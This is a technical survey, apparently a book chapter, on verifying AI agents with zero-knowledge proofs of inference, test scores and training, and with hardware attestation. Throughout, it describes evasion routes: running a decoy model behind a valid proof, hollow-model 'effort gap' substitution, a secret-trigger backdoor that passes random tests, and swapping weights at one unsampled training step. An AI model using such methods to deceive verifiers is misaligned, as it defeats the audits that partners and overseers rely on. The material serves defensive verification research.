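In the protocol so far, A must send B a fresh random number after each of B's messages. With the Fiat–Shamir transform, B instead hashes everything it has written so far and uses the result as the next random number. Changing any earlier message changes the hash unpredictably, so B can't control the result. B can then write the whole proof alone, and anyone can check it later, including a court or an auditor.

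This lets B try as many variants as it likes in private and publish only one that happens to work, whereas a live verifier would notice the first failed attempt to cheat. An error rate of one in two billion would be useless against that, so the designers draw the random numbers from far larger sets. The proven error rate is $2^{-103}$ in *Sable* and about $3 \times 10^{-37}$ in *NanoZK*.

Those figures hold only under certain cryptographic assumptions. The analyses treat the hash function as perfectly random, which no real function is. NanoZK also assumes that a certain problem about elliptic curves is hard, but a large quantum computer could solve it. Systems built only from hash functions avoid the elliptic-curve assumption.

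### Hiding the weights

Sumcheck by itself is not zero-knowledge. In the example, A learned that $b(10) = 25$. If A learns from a second proof that $b(20) = 45$, it can solve for both weights, 5 and 7. This takes longer for a real network with billions of weights, but *Sable* estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would be enough to leak a secret model. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and its designer, Tomer Solberg, intends the current version for open models and auditors.

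Other systems mask the revealed values with random numbers. In NanoZK, the prover publishes a commitment to the activations between each pair of layers and mixes a random quantity into it, which makes every possible value of the commitment equally likely, whatever the activations are. A sees the commitments and a proof that the committed activations satisfy the equations.

B's weights stay hidden from A, but B sees any prompt that A sends. Zhaohui Wang's design also lets the prover keep the input secret and show only a commitment to it. B's firm would probably want this, since the network's prompt may contain the firm's own attack data. A should be careful about agreeing, because the hidden part could contain an instruction such as "share if the file looks valuable, otherwise withhold". It would be safer for the firms to publish the instructions and hide only the data.

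### Proving times

Generating these proofs has quickly become faster. Zhaohui Wang reports that an earlier system, ZKML, took 67 minutes on a CPU to produce a proof for GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. In 2024, zkLLM handled models with 13 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues give its proving time as 803 seconds for one pass over 2,048 tokens on an A100, a data-centre GPU. A year later, *zkGPT* cut the time for GPT-2 to under 25 seconds on a CPU server.

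In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) argue that neither zkGPT nor zkLLM covered a full reply. They describe zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token and zkLLM as concentrating on particular components, although Xia and colleagues count both as proofs of a complete pass. Proving each new token separately would mean proving hundreds of passes over almost the same text. DeepProve instead proves one pass over the finished text, which gives the network's prediction at every position, and shows that the written tokens agree with those predictions.

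The largest model for which anyone has measured complete proofs is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. The proofs were generated with FlashProve, a system that Anthropic and academic collaborators released in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a defence against routing services that swap models and attackers who tamper with a reply. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) and *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) report its measurements.

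| System | Model and parameters | Prover's hardware | Tokens proved per second | Time to check one proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million | CPU server | 2.9 | 1 to 3.7 s | yes |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | CPU server | 1.4 | 1 to 3.7 s | yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | one workstation GPU | 44 | 19 s | no |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | one H100 GPU | 111 | 17 to 21 s | yes |

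The results in the last two rows are closer than they look. Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only part of the network, here about 17 billion parameters. FlashProve's work depends mainly on that number rather than the model's total size. Its speed is also the combined figure for 24 requests, which together take nearly four minutes. Razzaq gives 17 tokens per second for a single request, or about a minute for the maximum of 1,024 tokens.

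The two systems also prove different things. Sable proves that the model produced every token of the reply and stopped where the reply ends. If the model samples at random, Sable also proves that it used an agreed seed. *Sable* reports that FlashProve by default checks only the one token after the text, and that it does not cover random sampling. One token could be enough for A and B, because B's answer is "share" or "withhold". But the prompt would have to fit into 1,024 tokens, and many current models write pages of reasoning before they answer. If B's network does that, A also needs proof that the network produced the reasoning, since B could otherwise write reasoning by hand that leads to the answer it wants.

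The company Attestable has announced zero-knowledge proofs for Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model, at 53 tokens per second on one H100. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company calls these alpha results and has not published how long a proof takes in total or how much memory it needs.

### Measured and projected figures

Some of the other figures in this field are projections. Zhaohui Wang measured NanoZK's attention step, which relates each token to the others, up to a width of 256 numbers per token. Wang measured complete blocks, of which a network has many, only up to a width of 128, where one took 94 seconds on a CPU. GPT-2 has 12 blocks of width 768. At that width, Wang measured only the non-attention half of the block, which took 6.3 seconds, or 43 with the one-time setup. The 68-second figure for a whole block assumes a GPU that Wang did not use, and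 it implies about 14 minutes for the model. The paper compares the 43 and 68 seconds with zkGPT's 21.8 seconds, but zkGPT's time is for the entire model. NanoZK's advantages are that its proofs are about 83 kilobytes and that many machines can prove its layers in parallel.

Yunxiao Wang applied a proof system to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Converting the model to whole numbers expanded it from 680 gigabytes to 2.5 terabytes. The experiments timed individual components on a desktop workstation. One component, which encodes the positions of tokens, took 19,275 seconds, or more than five hours. The experiments show that parts of a very large model can be proved, but they do not demonstrate a proof of a complete answer.

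*OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) splits a network into standard operations, each with its own proof protocol, so that engineers can assemble a prover for a new architecture from existing parts. This flexibility could matter as much as speed, because a prover written for last year's architecture may be no use to B. The paper also reports smaller proofs that take less computation to check than those of earlier systems.

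### Cost compared with ordinary use

Pogorelec reports that FlashProve needs about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving of the same model, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running its whole-number version of the model. This comparison is more lenient because ordinary serving software may be faster than that version.

A provider would need dozens of times its present hardware to prove every answer. Proving a random one in a thousand would add only about 7% to its computing, but like all sampling, it would rarely catch rare cheating. A and B need a proof of just one decision. *Sable* puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, so cost hardly matters in their case.

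Proofs are slow partly because they need exact arithmetic with larger numbers and a commitment to every intermediate value, while AI chips are built for low-precision arithmetic. Xia and colleagues measured six provers and found that the main bottleneck changed with the proof system and the length of the input. Only three of the 20 hardware accelerators they reviewed had been tested on neural networks, all of them image models. Proofs can probably be made much faster, but speeding up one operation won't achieve this.

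Developers keep the sizes of the strongest current models secret, so it is difficult to say how far this is from them. Length may be a bigger obstacle than size. Google lists a context window of 256,000 tokens for Gemma 4 31B, while the longest proofs covered 1,024 tokens in FlashProve and 16,384 in Sable. The longest Sable proof took 398 seconds, and about half of the work was attention, which grows with the square of the length. A text 16 times as long would need 256 times as much attention work and 16 times as much of everything else. If no other limit applied, the proof would take about 15 hours. An agent that has read a large set of documents before deciding is therefore much harder to verify than one that answers a short question.

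### Valid proofs and *Decoy*

A valid proof about *Honest* doesn't stop B's firm from running *Decoy* for the exchange. The arithmetic statement $F(W, x) = y$ is true whether or not B acts on the answer.

A can solve this if the firms place both files with a neutral host that releases them only when it receives a valid proof that each committed network answered "share". B can still run *Decoy*, but can't use it to produce a valid proof of an answer that *Honest* didn't give. If B sends no proof, the host releases neither file. The firms would have to trust the host, but a short program could do its task.

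The firms also have to agree on the prompt beforehand. Otherwise B could try thousands of wordings, just as it could try many random seeds, until its network gave the answer B wanted. Sable's design prevents the search over seeds by deriving the seed from a number the client supplies.

### The effort gap

In July 2026, Gong and colleagues described another way to misread these proofs. A provider can announce a large architecture but commit to secret weights for which a much smaller model gives the same answers. It can then serve customers with the small model, and its proofs still pass every check because the large network with those weights would have produced the same output. Customers wrongly conclude that a large model did the work. Gong and colleagues call the difference between the work customers imagine and the work actually done the "effort gap".

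Gong and colleagues say explicitly that this is not a flaw in the soundness of the proof system. The proof correctly shows that some weights open the commitment and turn $x$ into $y$. It does not cover how the provider found $y$ or how good the weights are. The mistake is to read more into the proof, and they quote two examples from the cryptocurrency business. A glossary from the wallet maker Ledger says that such a certificate contains the model's size and confirms that a computation took place, and the data provider CoinGecko describes the proofs in similar terms.

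The reply is correct, but it doesn't help a customer who pays by model size and needs evidence about the committed weights themselves, such as an auditor's examination or tests of the model's ability. The trick works only while the weights are secret and nobody has linked the commitment to a known model. If Meta publishes the commitment for Llama 4 Maverick, for example, a reseller can't substitute its own weights.

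A is less exposed because it cares what B's network decides, not how much electricity the decision used. If an auditor has examined the committed weights and found that the network shares when it should, it doesn't matter to A that a smaller network would have decided the same way.

The gap does matter for rules that limit how much computing AI developers may do. Razzaq suggests that regulators could use FlashProve to confirm that hardware is serving customers, presumably instead of training a new model. If the regulator asks for proofs of only a sample of the answers, an operator could serve a hollow model using little computation, prove the sampled answers, and use the remaining hardware time for something else.

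## Zero-knowledge proofs about test scores and training history

A proof that B's network answered "share" covers only one prompt. If A and B will deal with each other every week, on matters nobody can list in advance, A needs evidence of how the network behaves in general. B can also prove broader claims about its hidden weights, including how the committed network scores on a test or which training produced it.

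### Proving a test score

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents a straightforward way to prove a test score. The prover runs its network on every question in a test set and produces a zero-knowledge proof for each answer. All the proofs refer to the same hash of the weights, so the prover can't switch to a better model for the hard questions. Anyone can check the proofs and count the correct answers. When the network later answers a real request, the verifier can demand a proof that weights with the same hash produced that answer.

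The full bundle of proofs reveals every answer, and a competitor could use the answers to train an imitation. To avoid this, the prover can publish only the score, along with one more proof that all the individual proofs are valid and that the score follows from them. But A may then miss uneven performance. South and colleagues mention facial recognition systems whose good overall accuracy hid much better results for white and male faces. An auditor would need the individual answers to find such a gap.

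In 2024, proving a single token of output from a language model with only 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds. Speed is no longer the main obstacle for short tests. At FlashProve's speed, proving a 400-billion-parameter model's one-word answers to 1,000 questions would take less than three hours on one GPU.

Longer answers need a grader, often another neural network called a reward model. Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *VRMaaS*, prove that scores were computed correctly for reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, at 50 to 206 seconds per score. They also found that a generic proof of the grader's computation can be misleading, because it stayed valid after they made six kinds of substitution in the record of which request, model and settings the score belonged to. Their system ties the proof to those details and rejected every substitution they tested. They don't claim to prove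 that the reward model is well trained, unbiased or aligned.

### Who chooses the questions

If B chooses the test, it can choose one that its network passes. A well-known public test is not much better, because B can train on the questions. In the extreme case, a network could memorise the right answers to 1,000 published dilemmas and behave differently everywhere else, and the proof of its perfect score would still be valid. South and colleagues concede that such a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

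The remedy is to fix the weights before anyone reveals the questions. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, use this order:

1. The auditor announces how it will compute the score and which range of scores passes.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them.
4. The trainer proves the score of the committed weights on those texts.

The system's name stands for "zero-knowledge proof of training", but it proves only how the finished network scores, not how the training went. The work needed for a proof therefore doesn't depend on the length of the training run. For texts of 512 tokens, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for 13 billion parameters. These figures are sums of separate timings for the network's operations, run on synthetic numbers. The team hasn't reported the time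 for one complete proof. Committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models, but only once per model.

The default score is the loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct next token. The auditor can also compare the loss on texts about two groups of people, or measure it on texts in which a model refuses a harmful request. A would measure the loss on the token "share" in situations where B ought to share.

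An average score can hide a serious failure. Suppose one network gives "share" a probability of 99% in all of 1,000 situations. Its average loss is about 0.0101. A second network gives "share" a probability of 99.9% in 999 situations and 0.1% in the last one, where it almost certainly withholds. Its average loss is about 0.0079, which is lower and therefore better, despite the failure. A should ask for the worst result or the number of failures instead.

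Even a perfect result on fresh questions doesn't guarantee that the network will share in the real exchange. If an auditor draws 1,000 situations at random and the network shares in all of them, the auditor can be 95% confident that its failure rate on situations of that kind is below about 0.3%. That would be enough for the stakes in the data-sharing game if the real exchange were another random draw. But B's firm may have trained a backdoor into the network, so that it withholds only when the prompt contains a certain 20-digit number. Random questions would almost never include that number, and B's firm could include it in the real exchange. Committing to the weights first prevents B from fitting them to the questions, but the network can still behave differently in tests than in real use. The auditor also needs new questions for each new version of the network, because B has seen the old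 ones.

### Properties that cover many inputs

Some proofs cover every input in a region, not only those in a test set. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) considers a bank that decides on loans with a secret network. Each applicant receives a decision, a number $\varepsilon$ and a proof. The proof guarantees that anyone, foreign worker or not, whose other details lie within distance $\varepsilon$ of the applicant's would get the same decision. Nobody has to agree on a test set, and a public commitment to the weights keeps the bank from using different networks for different customers.

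The method works on a common type of network that divides the space of possible applicants into regions and applies a linear formula in each. Starting from the applicant's region, an algorithm searches neighbouring regions in order of distance until it reaches a border where the decision flips. It repeats this for each value of the sensitive detail and keeps the smallest distance. The proof has to cover only the regions the algorithm visited, but the total number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Yadav and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers of two to eight neurons each. On German credit data, a certificate took 1.17 minutes on average.

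Later systems handle much larger networks. *FairZK* (2025) derives bounds on fairness from the weights and summary information about the inputs, and took 343 seconds for a network with 47 million parameters. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) proves that no small change to a given input can change the network's decision. To save time, the prover searches for suitable bounds outside the proof and then proves only that they hold. For a network with 2.9 million parameters, producing the proof took five minutes and checking it took ten seconds.

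These networks are still thousands of times smaller than today's language models. The properties also suit inputs like incomes or pixels, where "a small change" has a clear meaning. A would need a statement about every prompt in which B ought to share, and it is hard to see how to write that as a distance.

### What a proof of training contains

A might instead ask how B's firm trained the network. If the firm trained it to withhold when it receives a secret signal, something in the training data or procedure must have produced that behaviour. A proof of training shows that the committed weights came from running a declared procedure on declared data, without revealing the data or the weights.

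Before training starts, the trainer, B, commits to the network's architecture, the training procedure, the data, the initial weights and the random seed that determines the order of the data. Without these commitments, B could train the network however it liked and afterwards search for an acceptable training history to present. A should also contribute to the seed, so that B can't search for one that suits it.

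Training then repeats one kind of step many thousands of times:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t; x_t).$$

Here $w_t$ are the weights before the step, $x_t$ is the batch of examples for the step, $L$ is the loss, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the change. The gradient $\nabla L$ gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. (Practical methods use a more elaborate update, but with the same structure.)

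A toy network multiplies its input by a single weight, $w = 2$. The training example has input 3 and correct answer 9, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.1.

1. **Forward pass.** The network outputs 2 × 3 = 6, so the loss is ½ × (6 − 9)² = 4.5.
2. **Backward pass.** The gradient is (6 − 9) × 3 = −9.
3. **Update.** The new weight is 2 − 0.1 × (−9) = 2.9, which would give 8.7, much closer to 9.

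The proof has to show that the example is in the committed data at the position the seed determines, that all three calculations are correct, and that 2.9 is the weight in the trainer's next commitment. The next step starts from that commitment, so if the trainer proves every step, the final weights must have come from the declared start. A proof can also show that earlier proofs were valid, so A may need to check only one short proof at the end.

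Proving a training run takes far more computation than proving that a model gave a particular answer. Each matrix product in the forward pass requires two more in the backward pass, and the trainer has to prove all of them for every training step.

### Proofs of training up to 2026

Garg and colleagues published the first practical proofs of training in 2023, for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. In 2024, Kaizen and ZKAudit followed with proofs of training steps for small image-recognition networks. Confidential-DPproof, also from 2024, proves that training limited how much the model can reveal about any single training example. Liang and colleagues collected the resource requirements of all four systems. The table lists these alongside those of VeriLoRA, a newer system for language models.

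| System | Model | Parameters | Time for the prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | logistic regression | 1,000 | 600 s, plus 3,690 s for commitments |
| Kaizen, 2024 | VGG-11 | 10.1 million | 882 s per step, plus 218 s for commitments |
| ZKAudit, 2024 | MobileNet v2 | 3.5 million | 328 s per step |
| Confidential-DPproof, 2024 | logistic regression | 41,000 | 100 hours |
| VeriLoRA, 2026 | OPT-13B | 13 billion | 249 s per step, plus 554 s for commitments |

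At Kaizen's speed, 10,000 training steps would take more than three months to prove.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first described the system that became VeriLoRA in 2026. It proves fine-tuning, in which someone trains an existing model a little further for a particular purpose. The fine-tuning method, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to some of them. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, the thin matrices might hold about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The proof still has to cover the forward and backward passes, which run through the whole network. In tests on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, using one A100 GPU, proving took 122 to 249 seconds, commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds, and checking took less than 4 seconds.

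Those times are for a step with a single example. A thousand such steps on OPT-13B would take a little over nine days, and practical fine-tuning uses larger batches. Still, such a proof could help A if B's agent is a fine-tuned version of a public model, because outsiders have already studied the public model and the proof would tie B's changes to a committed set of examples.

### A proposal for the largest training runs

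Companies train the largest models on thousands of chips with rounded arithmetic, while the systems above prove a whole-number version of the calculation. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a different design in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. Nobody has built it yet. It has four main parts:

1. **Prior commitment.** Before the run, the trainer publishes one hash that covers the data, the initial weights and a secret specification of a training step. The specification fixes even the order in which the chips add numbers.
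2. **Merkle roots during the run.** At every step, the trainer's chips hash six sets of activations in each layer. The trainer publishes the roots of these hash trees in a chain, so it can't alter them later.
3. **Network observation.** A device on the cables between the machines hashes the traffic that passes through them.
4. **Random challenges.** The auditor commits to a random seed before the run and reveals it only once the trainer's record is final. The seed determines which steps and which numbers to check. The trainer reruns those steps and proves that the numbers fit the specification, the published roots and the observed traffic.

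The third part is needed because the trainer supplies everything else and could otherwise invent a consistent record of a run that never happened. In the stronger version, the auditor owns the device that does the hashing. In the weaker version, the trainer's own network cards do it, so the auditor has to trust the cards' manufacturer.

Freivalds' test doesn't work here because rounding can make an honest trainer fail it. The proof instead recomputes randomly chosen entries of each matrix product. If 1% of a product's entries are wrong, checking 4,605 random entries misses the error with probability $10^{-20}$. If 0.1% are wrong, that probability is 1%.

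The first intended use is to enforce limits on computing power. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, sets a threshold of about $10^{25}$ operations for models with systemic risk. Each proof would include a running total and show that it is still below the declared limit. The design suits this task well because exceeding the limit by much would leave traces in many places. A trainer who secretly used twice the declared data would have to use undeclared examples in half of the steps, and seven random checks would detect this with a probability above 99%.

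### Estimated costs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add roughly 2 to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters. They expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, which would be mid-2029.

Most of the overhead comes from making training deterministic. A challenged step must give exactly the same bits when the trainer repeats it, which rules out some of the fastest ways of using the chips. On a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100 GPUs, the team found that this slowed training by 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192. They then applied that range to a model almost 60 times larger and added an estimated 0.5 to 1.5% for hashing.

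The overhead rises with the length of the texts, so it could exceed 8.2%. The test also didn't include tensor parallelism, which splits each layer between the chips of one machine. The existing deterministic settings for tensor parallelism reduce communication speed by 64% or 89%. The team thinks that custom software could avoid this loss and that the effect on total training time would be small, but it hasn't tested either claim.

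Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues contrast their figure with an earlier estimate, attributed to Baker and colleagues, that zero-knowledge proofs would add about 500,000 times the computation of training itself. The new figure is much lower mainly because the scheme checks much less. Recomputing only sampled entries makes the proof of one step about 82,000 times smaller. In the team's example of a 100,000-step run, the auditor demands a proof of the full step only ten times, along with thousands of narrower checks.

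By their figures, proving one full step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost about $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the assumed training budget of $100 million. If the estimates hold, this is far below 500,000 times, but proving every step would still cost much more than 10% of the training budget.

The team lists thirteen open problems and considers the riskiest to be that nobody has yet proved the backward pass of a full language model in the arithmetic that GPUs use. The first goal is a model with a million parameters, and if the team meets a fundamental obstacle there, it would have to redesign the protocol. Chips also make random errors, perhaps 100 to 1,000 in a run of this size, and a dishonest trainer could try to pass off tampering as one of them.

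Several things are outside the basic design:

- mixture-of-experts models, because the choice of which weights process a token depends on the token;
- reinforcement learning, in which the model trains partly on its own outputs, so the trainer would have to prove those as well;
- training spread over several data centres;
- traffic between chips inside one machine, which the device on the cables can't see.

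The first two omissions are serious. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues themselves describe both techniques as increasingly important for the most capable models. They treat both as extensions and argue that verification must start with ordinary pre-training because every later stage builds on it.

### From a verified recipe to behaviour

If the protocol works and B's firm passes the audit, A learns that the firm followed its declared training procedure. Even if that procedure is a good one, A can't conclude from the audit alone that B's network will share, because the protocol doesn't measure how the trained network performs.

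Checking a random sample of steps doesn't fully establish that the trainer followed the procedure either. If 1% of the steps are false and the auditor checks 1,000 at random, the chance of missing every false one is about 0.004%. But if only one step among 100,000 is false, it has a 99% chance of being missed, and one may be enough for B's firm. At step 60,000, the firm could replace the weights with those of a different network and continue honestly from there. Every later step would pass, because each starts from the weights the previous one left. The auditor could close this gap by demanding a proof of every step, at roughly the cost calculated above.

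The proposal would let a trainer prove, from a random sample, that a public filter flags less than a certain share of the training texts, but this wouldn't rule out harmful texts. If the filter flags none of 10,000 sampled texts, then with 95% confidence it would flag fewer than about 0.03% of the whole set. In a set of a billion texts, that could still be about 300,000 texts. The limit also doesn't cover harmful texts that the filter misses.

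Even a perfectly verified training run on harmless data does not establish what the network learned. Suppose every training example shows an agent that shares when its partner shares. The network may have learned that rule, or it may have learned to share when the partner's message resembles the messages in the examples. Both rules fit the data equally well and lead to different behavior only in new situations. Finding out which rule a training recipe tends to produce requires training networks with it and studying them.

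A verified recipe is most valuable when B's firm didn't write it. If a neutral party chooses the data, the procedure and the seed, and the proof covers every step, B's firm has almost no opportunity to plant a backdoor. A then has to worry about accidental flaws rather than sabotage, and tests with fresh questions are much better at finding accidental flaws. Deterministic training also lets anyone with the recipe and enough computers reproduce the exact weights and examine them. But B's weights would then no longer be secret, and any private fine-tuning afterwards would need its own proof.

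## Attestation by secure hardware

The proofs described so far are about files and calculations, and none of them shows which program a computer is running. The processor can provide that evidence because it has to load a program before running it. Many current server chips can hash the software they load and sign a statement about it, called an attestation. On recent hardware, this slows a language model by a few percent, while a zero-knowledge proof takes dozens of times as much computing as producing the answer. But A has to trust the chip's manufacturer and everyone who can open the machine's case.

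Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, which is an area of the machine that the processor isolates from all other software, including the operating system and the administrator's tools. The processor usually encrypts the TEE's memory as well. Intel's SGX protects a single application, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a software imitation of a complete computer. Large language models run mostly on GPUs, and NVIDIA's H100 extends the protection to the GPU's memory.

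### Remote attestation step by step

As Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor*, remote attestation lets a distant user check that a TEE is running the expected software on a genuine machine. With B as prover and A as verifier, a typical version goes as follows:

1. B's machine starts up. The chip hashes the first piece of software before running it, that piece hashes the next one, and so on up to B's wrapper. The wrapper can also hash the weights when it loads them.
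2. A protected register collects the hashes. Each new component changes the register's value from $m$ to $H(m \,\|\, H(\text{component}))$. Software can add to the register but can't overwrite it, so the final value depends on everything B loaded.
3. A sends B a fresh random number $n$, called a nonce.
4. The TEE generates a new private key and a matching public key. The chip then signs a report containing $m$, $n$ and a hash of the public key. Its signing key derives from a secret inside the chip.
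5. A checks the signature, the manufacturer's certificate for the signing key, the firmware version and the nonce. It then compares $m$ with the value for software that it has decided to accept.
6. A uses the public key to set up an encrypted connection to the TEE.

The nonce keeps B from sending an old report. The public key keeps B's firm from having one program produce the report while another talks to A. If the firm loads *Decoy* in the TEE, the report contains *Decoy*'s hash and A ends the conversation. If it loads *Honest* in the TEE and runs *Decoy* outside, *Decoy* lacks the private key and can't read what A sends. So if the hardware works as intended, A can answer its first question, whether the disclosed program is the one that runs.

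Step 5 is useful only if A knows which source code each hash corresponds to. Developers can publish the source with build instructions that always produce the same file, bit for bit. Anyone can then repeat this reproducible build and compute the expected hash. Private Cloud Compute is Apple's service for running AI requests from phones and computers. Apple publishes every production build of it in a public log, and users' devices communicate only with servers whose measurements match the log.

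*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that knowing an agent runs on verified hardware is not enough to govern it. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes also attesting the agent's actions, by checking them against constraints derived from the job it was authorised to do. That could help an owner who supervises an agent over a long time. But in a single exchange, A would often learn of B's misconduct only after sending its data.

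### Two agents checking each other

A and B can check each other by running on the same platform. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a platform that hosts many mutually distrusting agents inside a single confidential virtual machine. The processor measures a small monitor program, which checks the rest of the software as it loads. Omega also checks the GPU's attestation before using the GPU.

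A user sends Omega a nonce and receives a report on the platform and the GPU. After each task, Omega issues a second report covering the agent's code, the model, any fine-tuning, the policy, the input and the result. It reuses earlier measurements of everything that hasn't changed. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds, the agent 1.6 seconds, and the input and output about 0.2 seconds.

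Bodea and colleagues use "mutual attestation" to mean that the virtual machine and the GPU, which have the same user, attest to each other. Two firms could adapt the design by placing both their agents on one Omega platform, each checking the platform separately, and exchanging the reports on their agents. Omega also checks every message between agents against a policy that the agents can't change. The team used an automated tool to prove the attestation protocol secure, assuming that the hardware's own reports are correct. However, the prototype lacks the hardware barrier meant to separate the agents from the platform, and the team ran its tests without the measured start-up.

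If A and B run on separate machines, they need a protocol between them. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, give every agent an identity card that names its developer, code package, operator and place of deployment. A global registry signs the card. A separate component, the kernel, holds the agent's private key and signs on its behalf. When A contacts B:

1. A's kernel checks both cards against the registry.
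2. It generates a random number that is valid for 60 seconds, signs it and sends it to B's kernel.
3. B's kernel checks the signature, generates and signs a random number of its own, and sends it back.
4. A's kernel checks B's signature. The agents then receive only the permissions that both cards allow, and B's policy can narrow these further.

Zou and colleagues also call this mutual attestation, but the signatures show only that each side holds the key belonging to a card. The exchange does not measure the running program. If B's firm controls its own kernel, *Decoy* can present *Honest*'s card. The paper assumes kernels are sound and suggests anchoring them in TEEs.

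Another weakness in the published steps is that each kernel signs the number it generated but not the one it received. Someone who recorded B's number and signature in an earlier meeting could send them to A, and the signature would still be valid. Zou and colleagues say such replays would fail because each number works only once and for a short time, but A can't easily check that for a number B chose. B should sign A's number too. *InterSAGE* is a design proposal and leaves detailed proofs and performance tests to later papers.

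A and B would do better to run the six steps of remote attestation in both directions and release data only after both reports pass. Their chips can come from different manufacturers. Otsuka and colleagues describe CrossGuard, a protocol that lets Intel and AMD enclaves attest to each other. Each agent then has good evidence of the other's code, which open-source game theory assumes each agent knows.

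If each program contains the hash of the program it will accept, the updates never end. Inserting B's hash into A's program changes A's hash, so B's program needs the new value, which changes B's hash again. The simplest solution is for both firms to run the same wrapper, which compares the other side's measurement with its own, as CliqueBot does with source texts. Alternatively, each firm can supply the expected hash as a setting at start-up, and the signed report can list it separately from the measurement.

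### An audit inside an enclave

TEEs can also support claims about how a model behaves. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) lists several projects that use them to certify a model's performance, fairness or safety more cheaply than zero-knowledge proofs can. One of these is *Attestable Audits* (2025), by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at the University of Cambridge. Their protocol lets an auditor test a secret model with secret questions, and has three stages:

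1. **Preparation.** This stage is optional. The developer loads the full model into an enclave, which compresses it and attests to the hashes of both versions. Others can then accept an audit of the compressed version as an approximation for the original.
2. **Audit.** The developer and the auditor each check the enclave's attestation. The developer then sends it the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions and test code. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither the model nor the test code can interfere with the measurements. It publishes one overall score in a public log, with an attestation that ties the score to the hashes of the model, code and questions.
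3. **Use.** A new enclave loads the model only if its hash matches the log. A user sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with an attestation that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit score.

An enclave can hide the test questions from B, unlike a zero-knowledge proof of a test score, so the auditor can reuse them for later versions of the model. The audit can still miss a backdoor, as any test can.

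Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEEs for its AWS cloud. These run on CPUs, so the team used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with its weights compressed to 4 bits each. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared the enclave with ordinary machines. The accuracy column shows results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy |
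|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 CPU cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 CPU cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 CPU cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, L40S GPU | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave costs 2.2 times as much as an ordinary CPU ($5.80 against $2.61) and about 48 times as much as a GPU ($0.12). The paper gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, which is easy to misread because that factor compares the GPU with the ordinary CPU, not with the enclave.

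Isolation accounts for little of this gap. With the same number of cores, the enclave was only 10% slower. It cost twice as much because AWS required a machine twice as large. Most of the remaining gap comes from running a language model without a GPU. Accuracy was lower than on the GPU mainly because of the compression and a shorter context. On the other two benchmarks, the enclave's summaries scored 0.47 for similarity to reference texts, compared with 0.58 on the GPU, and the rates of toxic answers were nearly the same, at 2.4% and 2.6%.

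At 1.84 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes four and a half minutes. FlashProve now proves tokens of a far larger model faster, although on much better hardware. Schnabl and colleagues guessed that a finished version of their system on confidential GPUs might cost about five times as much as ordinary use.

### Current costs and services

More recent measurements suggest that the isolation itself adds much less overhead than that. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites benchmarks on Intel TDX and H100 GPUs in which protection reduced throughput by 4 to 8%, and by less when the GPU handled many requests together. Omega lost under 3% on an H100. Its agents took on average 7% longer per turn than agents in ordinary virtual machines, and 36% longer than agents in containers, a lighter form of isolation.

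Designers have also tried to keep most of the computation on ordinary GPUs. In Slalom, a CPU enclave hands the matrix products to an untrusted GPU and checks the results with Freivalds' test. Such designs can expose secret weights. Forough and colleagues report that a common optimisation in these designs let researchers recover the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in about six minutes.

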